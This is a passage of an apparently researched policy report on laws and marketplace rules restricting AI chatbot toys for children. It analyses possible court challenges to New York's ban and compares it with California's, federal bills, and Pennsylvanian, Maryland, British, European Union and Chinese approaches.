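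The timing also suggests that the laws were not the main cause. A company that only wanted to comply could have sold AI toys in both states through the Christmas season, when toy sellers make much of their money, and would have had no legal reason to remove them worldwide. But bad test results were most embarrassing just before Christmas, and the coalition had asked for almost exactly what Amazon did next.

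The laws may still have made the decision easier. California and New York have about a sixth of the country's population, so AI toys were about to become a smaller business anyway. The laws may also help explain why the tests had more effect in 2026 than in 2025, though the letter and a second year of bad results are equally good explanations. eBay had another reason to act. After December 2 it was the only company the coalition had written to that had not acted, and sellers who could no longer sell AI toys on Amazon might have moved there.

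Walmart, Target and Macy's were the first to drop the toy cat, after a call from NBC. New York's signing of the ban can't explain that, though the retailers could have expected the ban because the legislature had passed it in June.

### Store rules compared with a legal ban

| | Amazon's rule | eBay's ban | New York's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | United States and Canada | Worldwide | New York State |
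| Start | Around December 2, 2026 | December 4, 2026 | February 22, 2027 |
| Toys covered | AI toys for children from brands without approval | Children's toys that connect to a companion chatbot | Toys for children 12 and under with an AI companion |
| What would end it | Approval of a brand, or a change of policy | A change of policy | A new law, a court ruling or expiry in February 2032 |

The stores' rules affect far more families than New York's law, but each applies to only one store. A company that can no longer sell a robot on Amazon can still sell it on its own website, where a parent in Buffalo can order it this month. From February 22, New York's law will ban that sale if the robot has an AI companion.

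Amazon acted within nine days of the letter, in the middle of the holiday season. New York took more than eleven months to go from Gounardes's bill to the ban's start date, though some of that delay gives shops time to sell or return their stock. Amazon's sellers may have had very little warning, and a small company with a warehouse full of plush cats in December could lose most of its annual sales.

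New York's rules are also much easier to examine than Amazon's. Anyone can read the statute and see how it changed between March and June and who voted for it. A toy maker that disagrees with the attorney general can argue its case before a judge. Outsiders have a short statement from Amazon and reporters' summaries of its requirements. If the company approved a brand next week, parents might first learn of it from search results. Amazon could also loosen the rule after Christmas, when fewer reporters will be looking at toys.

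Amazon can block a small outside seller's listing in minutes, while New York's attorney general would need time to find a seller overseas. Until December, however, Amazon mostly removed such listings after somebody complained, which is how the bunny came back in two days. Advance approval should work better because new sellers start out blocked, as long as Amazon recognizes the product as an AI toy. The law can in turn give marketplaces a reason to keep their blocks in place once the publicity fades.

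Neither approach does much for families who already own a toy. Someone who bought the Alilo bunny on Amazon in early November can still use it, and Alilo can still charge for the chatbot. The coalition asked for warnings and refunds, but Amazon and eBay mentioned neither in their statements. New York's law doesn't require refunds either, and it forbids parents to resell chatbot toys in the state. Parents elsewhere can no longer resell them on eBay, a common place for such sales.

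## Whether the ban could be overturned in court

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over New York's toy ban or publicly threatened to. The same is true of California's similar moratorium, which became law on September 10, according to CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026). On November 26, The Dispute Index listed it as "not yet known" whether a toy company or industry group would challenge New York's law before it takes effect. A challenger's best argument would be free speech. Arguments based on interstate commerce, federal law and vagueness look weaker. No court has yet applied any of the four to a chatbot toy.

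NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, has sued over two other New York technology laws, though neither suit concerns toys. On November 13 it challenged a law that makes websites display warnings written by the state (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). By November 25 it had also sued over the SAFE for Kids Act, arguing that the act violates the First Amendment (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*).

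The companies affected by the toy ban have been quieter. Accounts of the Toy Association's response to the signing mention no plan to sue. Miko has said it is working to comply with state laws. Amazon and eBay could easily afford a lawsuit but have less reason to bring one now that they have dropped most of these toys.

### Is a toy's conversation protected speech?

The First Amendment limits laws that restrict speech but leaves states much freer to regulate products. New York would say that its ban regulates a product, because it stops companies from selling a child a machine that acts like a loving bear but still lets anyone publish a story about one. A toy maker would answer that the machine's function is to talk, and that the state banned it because of how it talks.

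The toy maker would rely mainly on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the 2011 decision in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that games communicate ideas, as books and films do, and that a new medium gets the same basic protection as an old one. It also held that children have free-speech rights, including a right to receive speech the government thinks is bad for them.

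New York could answer that people wrote the dialogue in those games, while nobody at a toy company chooses what a chatbot toy says to a child. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida found this kind of distinction serious enough to let Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's death go forward. She was not ready, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. But she let the company raise the rights of its users, who may have a right to hear a chatbot even if it has no speech rights of its own. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

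The First Amendment question is still open in other cases. The widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Her case concerns whether a company must pay for past harm, while a toy maker would be seeking permission to sell a product, so a ruling for either side would only partly settle the matter for toys.

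A California ruling from August may help New York more. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a judge refused to block limits on personalized social media feeds for minors, reasoning that such a feed is a "mirror" of the user's interests and not free speech. A companion toy also works from what it has stored about the child, but it composes new sentences, which looks more like speech than selecting and ordering posts as a feed does.

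### Does the ban depend on what the toy says?

If a court decided that the ban restricts speech, the outcome would depend heavily on which test the court applied. A law that singles out speech for its content must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive rule would work. Few laws survive this test. A law that restricts speech for reasons unrelated to its content faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires the law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

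New York's definition of an AI companion gives the toy maker an argument against the ban, because two of its three conditions depend on the subject of the conversation. The system must ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A robot that remembers everything a child says about volcanoes is legal, but it may be banned if it remembers everything she says about her worries.

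The state would reply that the definition covers how a toy behaves, not the message it conveys. A companion toy is banned whether it tells the child that friendship is wonderful or that friends are a waste of time. The first condition, using stored information to encourage further use, doesn't depend on the topic. I find it hard to say which reading a judge would prefer.

This difficulty arises partly because the law is narrow. A ban on every talking toy would look more like an ordinary product regulation, but it would also restrict far more speech.

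### How much evidence would New York need?

If a court applied strict scrutiny, New York would have trouble showing that its evidence is strong enough. California lost in *Brown* partly because its studies showed a correlation between violent games and aggression but did not prove that the games caused it. The Court said that the state bore the risk of uncertainty and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". That standard is nearly the opposite of the precautionary principle that supporters of the toy ban invoke. New York's evidence is also weakest on attachment, the ban's main target.

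The ban is also stricter in one respect than the California law, which still let parents buy violent games for their children. New York's law leaves parents no such choice about chatbot toys, and the justices in *Brown* doubted that a state could claim to support parents' authority by restricting what children may have.

Challengers could also argue that New York's own October law, which already forbids operators to offer minors several companion features, is less restrictive and makes a ban unnecessary. The state could answer that policing a toy's software after the sale is harder than preventing the sale. The October law also helps the state, because the Court faulted California for restricting violent games while ignoring violence in other media, and New York can say that it regulates chatbots on phones and tablets too.

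New York's evidence might satisfy intermediate scrutiny, which gives lawmakers more room to make predictions. Several recent rulings have also favored states that restrict what minors can reach online. In 2025 the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check ages. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio over its social media law for minors, a decision that Techdirt, a technology site critical of such laws, attributed to "moral panic". These laws require an age check or a parent's involvement, whereas New York's ban removes the toys altogether.

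Courts have blocked parts of California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act on free-speech and vagueness grounds, but in 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected a challenge to the whole act as a content-based restriction on speech, according to *Companion chatbots* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a separate chatbot bill. Decisions from the Sixth and Ninth Circuits do not bind federal judges in New York but may persuade them.

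A federal judge recently dismissed the National Retail Federation's constitutional challenge to New York's AI pricing transparency law (MLex's *New York defends AI pricing transparency law*). The ruling is a modest precedent for the toy ban, because the pricing law requires disclosure, and courts generally let states require businesses to disclose plain facts. In July 2025, Steve Padilla, who wrote California's toy moratorium, raised possible constitutional problems with his earlier bill on companion chatbots (Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025)).

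### Toys from other states

Most chatbot toys come from outside New York, so a maker could argue that the state is regulating the national market. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not favor their own businesses over those from other states. Courts sometimes strike down even a law that treats both equally, if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

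The Supreme Court made such challenges harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. The state imports nearly all its pork, so the cost of new pens fell mainly on farmers elsewhere. The Court let the law stand. It held that a law isn't invalid merely because it has large effects in other states, although the justices disagreed about how to weigh burdens against benefits.

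New York's position looks stronger than California's was when it defended its pork law. The ban treats a Brooklyn start-up and a Texas company alike when they sell in New York. It also forbids manufacture there, which puts an extra burden on the local firm. Complying is cheaper than rebuilding a pig farm, since a toy maker may need only a software update. A small firm that cannot tell where its toys end up would have a stronger argument against the ban, but it would need to show the cost in detail.

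### Do federal toy and privacy laws override the ban?

A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. When a federal safety standard covers a risk of injury from a product, the Consumer Product Safety Act expressly bars states from setting their own standard for the same risk unless the two are identical.

Federal toy standards cover hazards such as small parts, magnets and batteries, but none covers what a chatbot says or whether a child grows attached to it. Feldman's statement that the commission does not regulate content would help New York here. The act also defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness, and emotional dependence does not obviously fit that definition. If the commission later adopted a standard for AI toys, a company would have a stronger argument, at least for the risks the standard covered.

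COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, raises a closer question. It requires online services for children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information, and it bars states from imposing liability that is "inconsistent" with how it treats the activities it regulates. A toy maker could argue that COPPA lets it store a child's conversations once a parent agrees, while New York bans a toy partly because it stores them.

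New York could reply that a company can easily obey both laws. COPPA does not give anyone a right to sell a toy, and the state bans a combination of features, of which memory is only one. The Ninth Circuit held in *Jones v. Google* that COPPA does not preempt state laws that are consistent with it. That case involved state claims over conduct that COPPA already forbids, so it does not fully settle whether a state can restrict a company that has the parent's consent.

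### Is "AI companion" too vague?

The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and to give officials enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulations with civil penalties, but less where the wording may discourage speech.

It would be hard to strike down the whole law as vague, because some toys clearly fit its definition, such as a plush bear that brings up a girl's worries two days after she shares them. Other cases are less clear. A toy maker could fairly ask what counts as a "sustained" relationship, or whether a favorite dinosaur is a matter personal to a child. The uncertainty about "prior interactions" is more serious. The maker of a borderline toy would do better to argue that the law is unclear as applied to that toy.

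The Supreme Court upheld similar wording in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). A town had required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, and the Court thought "designed" clear enough because it referred to features the manufacturer had built in. New York's definition likewise depends on what a system is designed to do.

New York's definition also avoids a problem that the California Senate Judiciary Committee identified in the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, whose rules depended on subjective judgments about possible detriment to a child. The New York definition lists features, and applying it does not require deciding whether they harm anyone.

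The Civil Justice Association of California objected that the definition of "toy" in California's bill could reach products that companies don't mainly design or market as toys, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Toys* (2026). That objection is weaker against New York's ban, which borrowed a federal definition that companies have used for years. The California Retailers Association wanted shops to be liable only if they knew that a product broke the law, a condition that New York's ban also lacks. Such a condition would have made the ban easier to defend against a vagueness claim, because a shop could not break it by an honest mistake.

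### Washington's campaign against state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The suggested grounds were that such laws interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with federal rules. The order also called for a proposed federal law that would override state AI laws, but not "otherwise lawful" state protections for child safety.

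That exemption limits only what the administration may propose to Congress. It does not forbid the task force to sue over a child-safety law, and the words "otherwise lawful" leave room to argue that a particular law is unconstitutional. Still, a suit against a ban on chatbot toys would be awkward for an administration that has publicly promised to leave such protections alone.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The administration needs either a court ruling or a valid federal law to do that. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, contends that no president or agency can cancel a state law, and has contested every federal attempt since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that, as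 of June 2026, states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's order.

The Justice Department has backed at least one company against a state law. In August it filed a statement of interest supporting xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Minnesota's ban on technology that makes fake nude images of people (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). Such a statement gives the government's view in a case somebody else has brought, so the department could support a toy maker without having to sue over a child-safety law. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported another federal proposal, in July, that objected to state AI laws on ideological grounds and specifically mentioned a Colorado law on "algorithmic discrimination", but that dispute has little to do with toys.

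Congress had not passed a general law overriding state AI laws by early December. The White House's March 20 call for uniform rules also favored "preserving states' ability to address local concerns", according to The Toy Association's summary. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override some state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. New York's ban targets the sale and manufacture of toys, so that wording probably wouldn't override it.

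Unpassed bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) wrote that members of the new Congress want heavier regulation but would need to get any bill past a president who prefers light regulation. A broad federal override therefore seems unlikely before February 22.

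### Who could sue, and when?

A challenger needs standing, which means a real injury that the law causes and a court can remedy. A company that sells companion toys in New York would have standing because it must change the toys or stop selling them. A trade association could sue on behalf of members that sell them. A parent who wants to buy a banned toy might claim a right to receive its speech, but that claim would be less certain. A model provider such as OpenAI would have even more difficulty showing standing, since the ban probably doesn't apply to it.

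To show that it faced a penalty, a retailer challenging the ban might have to argue that it counts as an "operator", the reading of the statute it would least like a court to adopt. It could avoid this by pointing to the attorney general's separate power to sue businesses over repeated illegal acts.

A company can challenge the ban in federal court before breaking it if the company plans to do something the law appears to forbid and faces a credible threat of enforcement. New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) makes that threat easier to show because it lets the attorney general act against an operator who "is about to engage in" a banned sale. The company would sue the attorney general, Letitia James. California's moratorium may be harder to challenge in advance because, as the bill stood in June, it relied on lawsuits by people injured by a violation,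 so there was no obvious official to sue.

A company could also wait for New York to sue it and then argue that the law is unconstitutional. That would be risky, because the daily penalties could add up in the meantime.

Waiting also carries a risk for a company that wants a quick ruling. In the Minnesota case, a judge asked xAI why it had taken three months to challenge a law it called urgent, according to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026). A follow-up in September, Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), criticized a ruling that found a delay of almost three months undercut the claim of irreparable harm. New York's toy law takes effect 90 days after signing, so a company that sued in mid-February would have waited about as long. NetChoice moved faster, suing over New York's social media feed rules at least two months before they take effect on January 25 (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media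 feed rules*, 2026). A toy maker on the same schedule would file by about December 23.

### What a judge would weigh before blocking the law

A company that wanted to keep selling after February 22 would ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends enforcement while the case continues. The company would have to show that it will probably win and that, without the order, it would suffer harm that a later judgment couldn't repair. The judge would also compare the harm to each side and consider the public interest.

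Courts usually treat even a short loss of free-speech rights as irreparable, so the first requirement would matter most in a First Amendment case. Lost sales normally aren't irreparable, because money can make up for them. But states are generally immune from damages in federal court, so a toy maker could argue that it would never recover a season's income lost in New York. The state would answer that the company can sell toys without companion features in the meantime, and that nobody can undo harm to a child.

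Even a successful request for an injunction might not bring the toys back to every shop. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not block a policy for people who are not part of the case. If Miko won an injunction, it could keep selling its robot, but New York could still enforce the ban against Curio. A trade association could win wider relief, but probably only for its members.

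## Similar bans and bills in other states and countries

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a ban on AI companion toys, Senate Bill 867, on September 10, 2026, about two and a half months before Hochul signed New York's law. By then, members of Congress and legislators in Pennsylvania and Maryland had also proposed laws on AI toys, and the European Union had adopted new toy rules. These measures could not have been reactions to New York's signing, though some lawmakers may have followed the bill's progress in Albany.

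### How California settled on under 16

California State Senator Steve Padilla had a draft of his bill by December 31, 2025, more than two months before Gounardes introduced his in New York. New York's legislature passed its bill in early June, and California's passed Padilla's on August 31. Padilla's bill became the country's first such law because Governor Newsom signed it within days, while Governor Hochul did not sign New York's until November.

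California's draft bill (California State Senate, 2025) covered toys for children aged 12 or younger, the same age limit as New York's ban. A February amendment extended it to toys for children under 18. In March, the Reason Foundation objected that the new limit went well beyond the ages in existing toy safety standards.

Lawmakers changed the definition of a toy twice more in August, according to the versions published by CalMatters. They first replaced "designed or intended by the manufacturer" with "designed, marketed, or manufactured", so a seller's advertising can now be enough to make something a children's toy. They then lowered the age limit to under 16, on August 27 according to the dates in LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026). Hinduja's criticism of the bill appeared the day before and describes the broader version.

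Even Senator Steve Padilla's office was inconsistent about the law's age limit, which is under 16. Its announcement after the final vote, *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, gives the limit as under 16 in two places and under 18 in another.

The bill passed the Senate 39–0 in May and the Assembly 74–1 in August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes without a dissenting vote. Two of its eleven sponsors were Republicans. Padilla argued that parents already rely on safety laws for ordinary toys and that the state needed time to apply the same standards to the technology inside toys. In his announcement, he cited researchers' findings about sexual conversations, dangerous objects, addictive features and privacy, but did not mention New York.

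### Which toys California bans

California bans toys that include a "companion chatbot", a term from its existing chatbot law. The final text, which CalMatters reproduces, defines this as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by having human-like features and "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

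California's definition is broader than New York's, which also requires unprompted questions about emotions. A plush owl for six-year-olds that remembers a girl's favorite stories and greets her by name, but talks about feelings only when she raises the subject, appears to fall outside New York's ban. California would probably ban it because it behaves like a person and can keep up a relationship from one day to the next.

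California's ban also depends on what the chatbot can do, while New York's depends on what the company designed it to do. A manufacturer could not avoid California's ban just by showing that it never intended the chatbot to act as a friend.

The talking dinosaur that erases every conversation is a harder case because its maker could argue that it cannot sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. But the definition introduces that ability with the word "including", so it may be only one example of how a chatbot meets social needs. A court that read the law this way could find that the dinosaur met a child's social needs in a single afternoon.

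The law exempts video game characters that can discuss only the game. It also exempts stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response. A robot maker could claim that its product is a smart speaker, but that argument would fail if the robot remembered its owner and acted as a friend.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Child's age | Under 16 | 12 or younger |
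| Toys banned | Toys with a chatbot capable of meeting social needs | Toys with an AI companion that has memory, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a personal dialogue |
| Start | January 1, 2027 | February 22, 2027 |
| End | January 1, 2031 | February 22, 2032 |
| Main enforcement | Lawsuits by people injured by a violation | Lawsuits by the attorney general |
| Money at stake | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Up to $15,000 per day for each violation |
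| Required study | None | None |

If no legislature changes the dates, companies will be able to sell companion toys in California for almost 14 months while New York still bans them.

### Who would sue in California?

California relies mainly on private lawsuits for enforcement. According to the State Assembly's analysis of the bill, an injured person can sue for a court order, damages and attorney's fees. New York's attorney general does not have to show that a toy injured anyone.

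The difference could matter for a company that sells many toys. Suppose it sells 5,000 banned robots over 100 days. In California, it would owe at least $5 million if every buyer proved an injury and a court counted each sale as a violation. In New York, it would face up to $1.5 million if a court treated the sales as one continuing violation, and far more if the court counted each robot separately.

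But buyers may not want to sue. A parent who chose a talking bear and likes it has little reason to, and a parent who dislikes it might just ask for a refund. California's ban may therefore depend on class-action lawyers. The attorney general and local prosecutors could also sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices in general.

Shops would find it harder to argue that they aren't liable under California's ban. It applies to any "person" who sells a covered toy, and it doesn't limit civil liability to operators the way New York's enforcement clause does.

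### A robot for ages 13 to 15

A company could sell a $250 robot as a toy for ages 13 to 15. The robot could remember what a girl tells it, ask about her mood when she comes home from school and talk with her about her friends.

A company might make a companion robot for 13- to 15-year-olds. From January 1, 2027, nobody could sell it in California, because its buyers are under 16 and it can meet their social needs. New York's toy ban wouldn't cover it, because the federal definition that the state borrowed stops at age 12. But if the company's advertising showed ten-year-olds playing with the robot, New York's attorney general could argue that it was really a toy for younger children.

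A 14-year-old girl in Buffalo could buy the robot in March 2027, but the company would still have to change how it behaves in New York. The October law on chatbots protects everyone under 18, so from January 1 the robot may not ask her uninvited questions about her emotions or use personal matters she disclosed in an earlier session.

Removing those features might not make the robot legal in California, because it could still chat like a friend. Relabeling it for ages 16 and up would help only if the company also designed and marketed it for older teenagers. Under Padilla's original draft, which set the age limit at 12, the company could have sold the robot in both states.

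### A national ban in Congress

Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, introduced a bill for a federal ban on April 20, 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8382* (2026) would cover far more toys than either state law because it defines a chatbot as technology that uses AI or machine learning "to engage in interactive conversations with a user". The chatbot doesn't have to have a memory or act as a companion, so the bill would ban even a toy dinosaur with no memory.

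The bill uses the same federal definition of a children's toy as New York, so it covers toys for children aged 12 and under. It also covers "child care articles", which are products that help children aged three and under to sleep, eat or teethe. It would ban a crib soother that held conversations but not one that only played recorded lullabies.

Moore's ban would begin 180 days after the bill became law and have no end date. It would forbid importing the toys as well as making and selling them. It would also forbid anyone to "otherwise convey" one to another person, so giving a used toy to a grandchild would technically be illegal.

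*Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (Office of Congressman Blake Moore, 2026) gives privacy, addictive play and explicit content as the main reasons for the bill. It also makes Cross's point that many AI companies say young children should not use their chatbots. This point supports a temporary ban better than a permanent one, because a company could later build a model for children.

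The bill would treat a violation as a breach of the Consumer Product Safety Act. According to PolicyRisk's *Ban AI Chatbots in Children's Toys* (2026), this would let the Consumer Product Safety Commission order recalls and impose penalties. The commission would only have to show that a toy contained a chatbot, rather than measure the toy's effect on a child's emotions, which it has told Congress it lacks explicit authority to do.

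Moore's bill has support from both parties, but its only listed cosponsor is Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who joined on April 29. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and PolicyRisk lists no votes on it. It will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, so Moore would probably have to introduce it again.

### The Senate's alternative is a study

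A U.S. Senate bill would require research on AI chatbot toys, which New York's final law does not. Senators Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, introduced the *Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act of 2026* on July 29. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it by voice vote a week later, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

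Duckworth's substitute version of the U.S. Senate's *Children’s Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act of 2026* (2026) would have the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine start a study within six months. The study would cover physical, mental, emotional and social harm to children at different ages, what children learn from the toys, how many parents use parental controls, and what companies may do with a child's personal information. New York's first bill included a study of several of the same questions, but lawmakers dropped the study.

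The bill would require the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Product Safety Commission to give Congress a joint plan within two years, recommending laws or regulations, including any requirement for periodic independent reviews of the toys. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026, the plan would be due by December 2028. California legislators would then have about two years to use it before their state's ban expires, and New York legislators would have more than three.

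The substitute, however, sets a deadline for starting the study but not for finishing it, so the agencies' plan could be due to Congress before the researchers finish. The committee made further changes when it adopted the text, and Congress could easily add a completion deadline.

The Duckworth-Murkowski bill would leave the toys on sale during the study, so it is closer to the "study approach" that The Toy Association favors than to New York's law. Duckworth's language is much harsher than the industry's, however. She said the chatbots "were never meant to be used by young children" in *Duckworth-Murkowski Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children from Dangers of AI Toys* (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, 2026). The announcement cites PIRG's tests but not New York's bill. Like Moore's proposal, the bill will expire in January if Congress does not pass it.

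On the same day, the committee also approved the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would restrict how long a chatbot may keep and use its memory of conversations with a minor. If the act's definitions cover toys, it could weaken one of the features that make a toy a companion, even in states with no toy ban.

### Pennsylvania's three-year proposal

Pennsylvania came closest to New York's approach. State Representative Joe Ciresi introduced House Bill 2637 on June 15, less than two weeks after the New York legislature passed its bill. Ciresi's bill would ban the manufacture, distribution and sale of toys containing AI chatbots for three years.

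State Rep. Joe Ciresi explained his bill in his office's *Ciresi proposes moratorium on AI chatbots in children’s toys*. He said reports by PIRG and NBC News had raised his concerns, and he did not mention New York. He also said relationships with AI toys lack the mutual accountability and emotional give-and-take of human ones, an argument very close to Gounardes's.

A House committee heard testimony on September 28. According to the Altoona Mirror's *Panel weighs 3-year pause on sales of AI-enabled toys* (2026), all but one witness favored a moratorium. Prinstein told the committee that AI "is certainly not ready for children and adolescents" and warned that they might rely on it instead of thinking for themselves. Dana Suskind, a pediatric surgeon at the University of Chicago, considered AI more powerful than social media because companies build it to foster attachment.

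Both later joined the coalition that wrote to Amazon and eBay. Their support in several places shows that the campaign is well organized, but it does not give Pennsylvania separate evidence.

Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, asked legislators to add a study of which AI models the toys use, how companies test them and what happens to children's data. The study would have addressed the main weakness of New York's ban as a pause for research.

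Charlotte Hickcox, The Toy Association's state affairs director, testified against Pennsylvania's bill. She said that "a multi-year ban is not needed" and that it would cover toys that pose no risk. Her second point is stronger against this bill than against New York's law if the bill covers any toy with an AI chatbot, as the article describes. The association had publicly opposed moratoriums at least eight weeks before Hochul signed New York's law.

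LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists ten sponsors for the Pennsylvania bill, all Democrats, and shows no progress beyond committee. The state's two-year legislative session ended on November 30, so supporters would have to reintroduce the bill in 2027. By then they could cite bans in force in two other states.

### Maryland tried rules instead

A Maryland bill that would have regulated AI toys without banning them died in the spring. Delegates introduced it on February 12, before New York had a bill, and held a hearing on March 3. The Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act* (2026) page lists no later action, and Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* reported in June that the bill had died.

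The Maryland bill proposed specific rules to address several objections to AI chatbot toys. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) describes a safety assessment that a manufacturer would have to carry out before selling a toy, every year afterward, and after any significant change to the toy's AI. The last requirement addresses the problem of remote updates.

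Manufacturers would not have been allowed to advertise a toy as an emotional companion, a substitute parent or a counselor. They would have had to delete a child's data after 12 months unless a parent renewed consent, and to tell parents about a data breach within 48 hours of discovering it. Violations could have led to penalties of up to $50,000 each and a mandatory recall.

The marketing rule left a gap, because a company could have stopped calling its toy bear a companion even if the bear still acted like one. Manufacturers would also have assessed the safety of their own toys, though the state's review panel would have audited toys independently.

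State analysts put the cost at about $408,000 in the first year, mostly for four employees: a lawyer, two technologists and an administrator. The total over five years would have been about $2.5 million. That is small for a state budget, but two technologists would have had trouble testing more than 50 toys, because each would have required thousands of conversations, and more after every major update. A ban is cheaper to enforce because officials only have to show that a toy has the forbidden features.

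### Chatbot laws that also reach toys

Some states regulate chatbots in general, and these laws may apply to chatbots in toys. In a June 1 update, The Toy Association counted at least ten states that had enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar technology in 2026. In a March notice, it warned members that the measures in Washington and Oregon could apply to every kind of AI product.

Washington's law restricts chatbots from fostering emotional attachment or encouraging isolation from family. It also requires hourly reminders that the user is talking to an AI. Chatbot toys might have to give these reminders too, though a four-year-old may not understand them. Oregon's law requires a reminder every three hours to take a break and bans reward systems that encourage more use.

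These laws resemble New York's October law more than its toy ban, since they restrict what a chatbot does without banning its sale. Both legislatures passed them by late March, before New York's toy bill came to a vote.

### Britain is still consulting

Britain had discussed the toys but not banned them when Hochul signed New York's ban. Members of the House of Lords had raised the issue in late October 2026, and the government had consulted on toy safety and the duties of online marketplaces, according to Verghese (2026) in *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop*.

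The marketplace part could matter most, because a British regulator could enforce rules against Amazon much more easily than against the little-known outside sellers behind most of the toys. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 already lets ministers write new rules for products and online marketplaces without another act of Parliament, which supports Wright's complaint that the government has the power to act but has not used it.

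### The European Union's rules start in 2030

The European Union chose regulation a year before New York's ban was signed. Its Toy Safety Regulation (Regulation 2025/2509) became law at the end of 2025 and will apply in full from August 1, 2030. It covers toys for children under 14 and requires manufacturers to assess a toy's hazards before selling it, including risks to children's mental health from digital toys.

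American toy law has no such requirement. The EU requirement's effect on AI toys will depend on how manufacturers have to show that they comply. Under the EU's existing system, a company can usually check its own toy if official European standards cover all the relevant hazards. If the standards leave a gap, an outside body has to examine the toy. A weak standard on mental health could therefore be worse for children than none, because it might let companies approve their own companion toys.

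The EU's AI Act also applies. It prohibits AI that exploits a person's age to distort their behavior in a way likely to cause significant harm. The European Parliament has given the example of voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behavior in children. A toy that urged a child to play with matches would fit that description better than one that answered a question about how to light them.

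American legislators may be able to learn from the EU regulation. California's ban ends five months after the regulation starts to apply, which is too soon to learn much. New York's legislators will have almost 19 months of European experience to study before their ban expires.

### China regulates the companion service

Chinese factories make many of the world's AI toys, so China's rules could affect what children elsewhere play with. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with users emotionally. The draft came more than two months before New York's bill.

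The Chinese draft addressed the same worry about attachment as New York's law. It would have barred companies from designing a service to replace social contact or make users dependent on it. Companies would have needed a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor, so parents could have chosen companion toys that parents in New York will no longer be able to buy. Companies would also have had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

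The draft rules covered services offered to the public in China, not exports, so a manufacturer in Shenzhen could comply at home and ship the same toy bear to Ohio with different software. Of the American proposals, only Moore's bill would expressly ban importing it.
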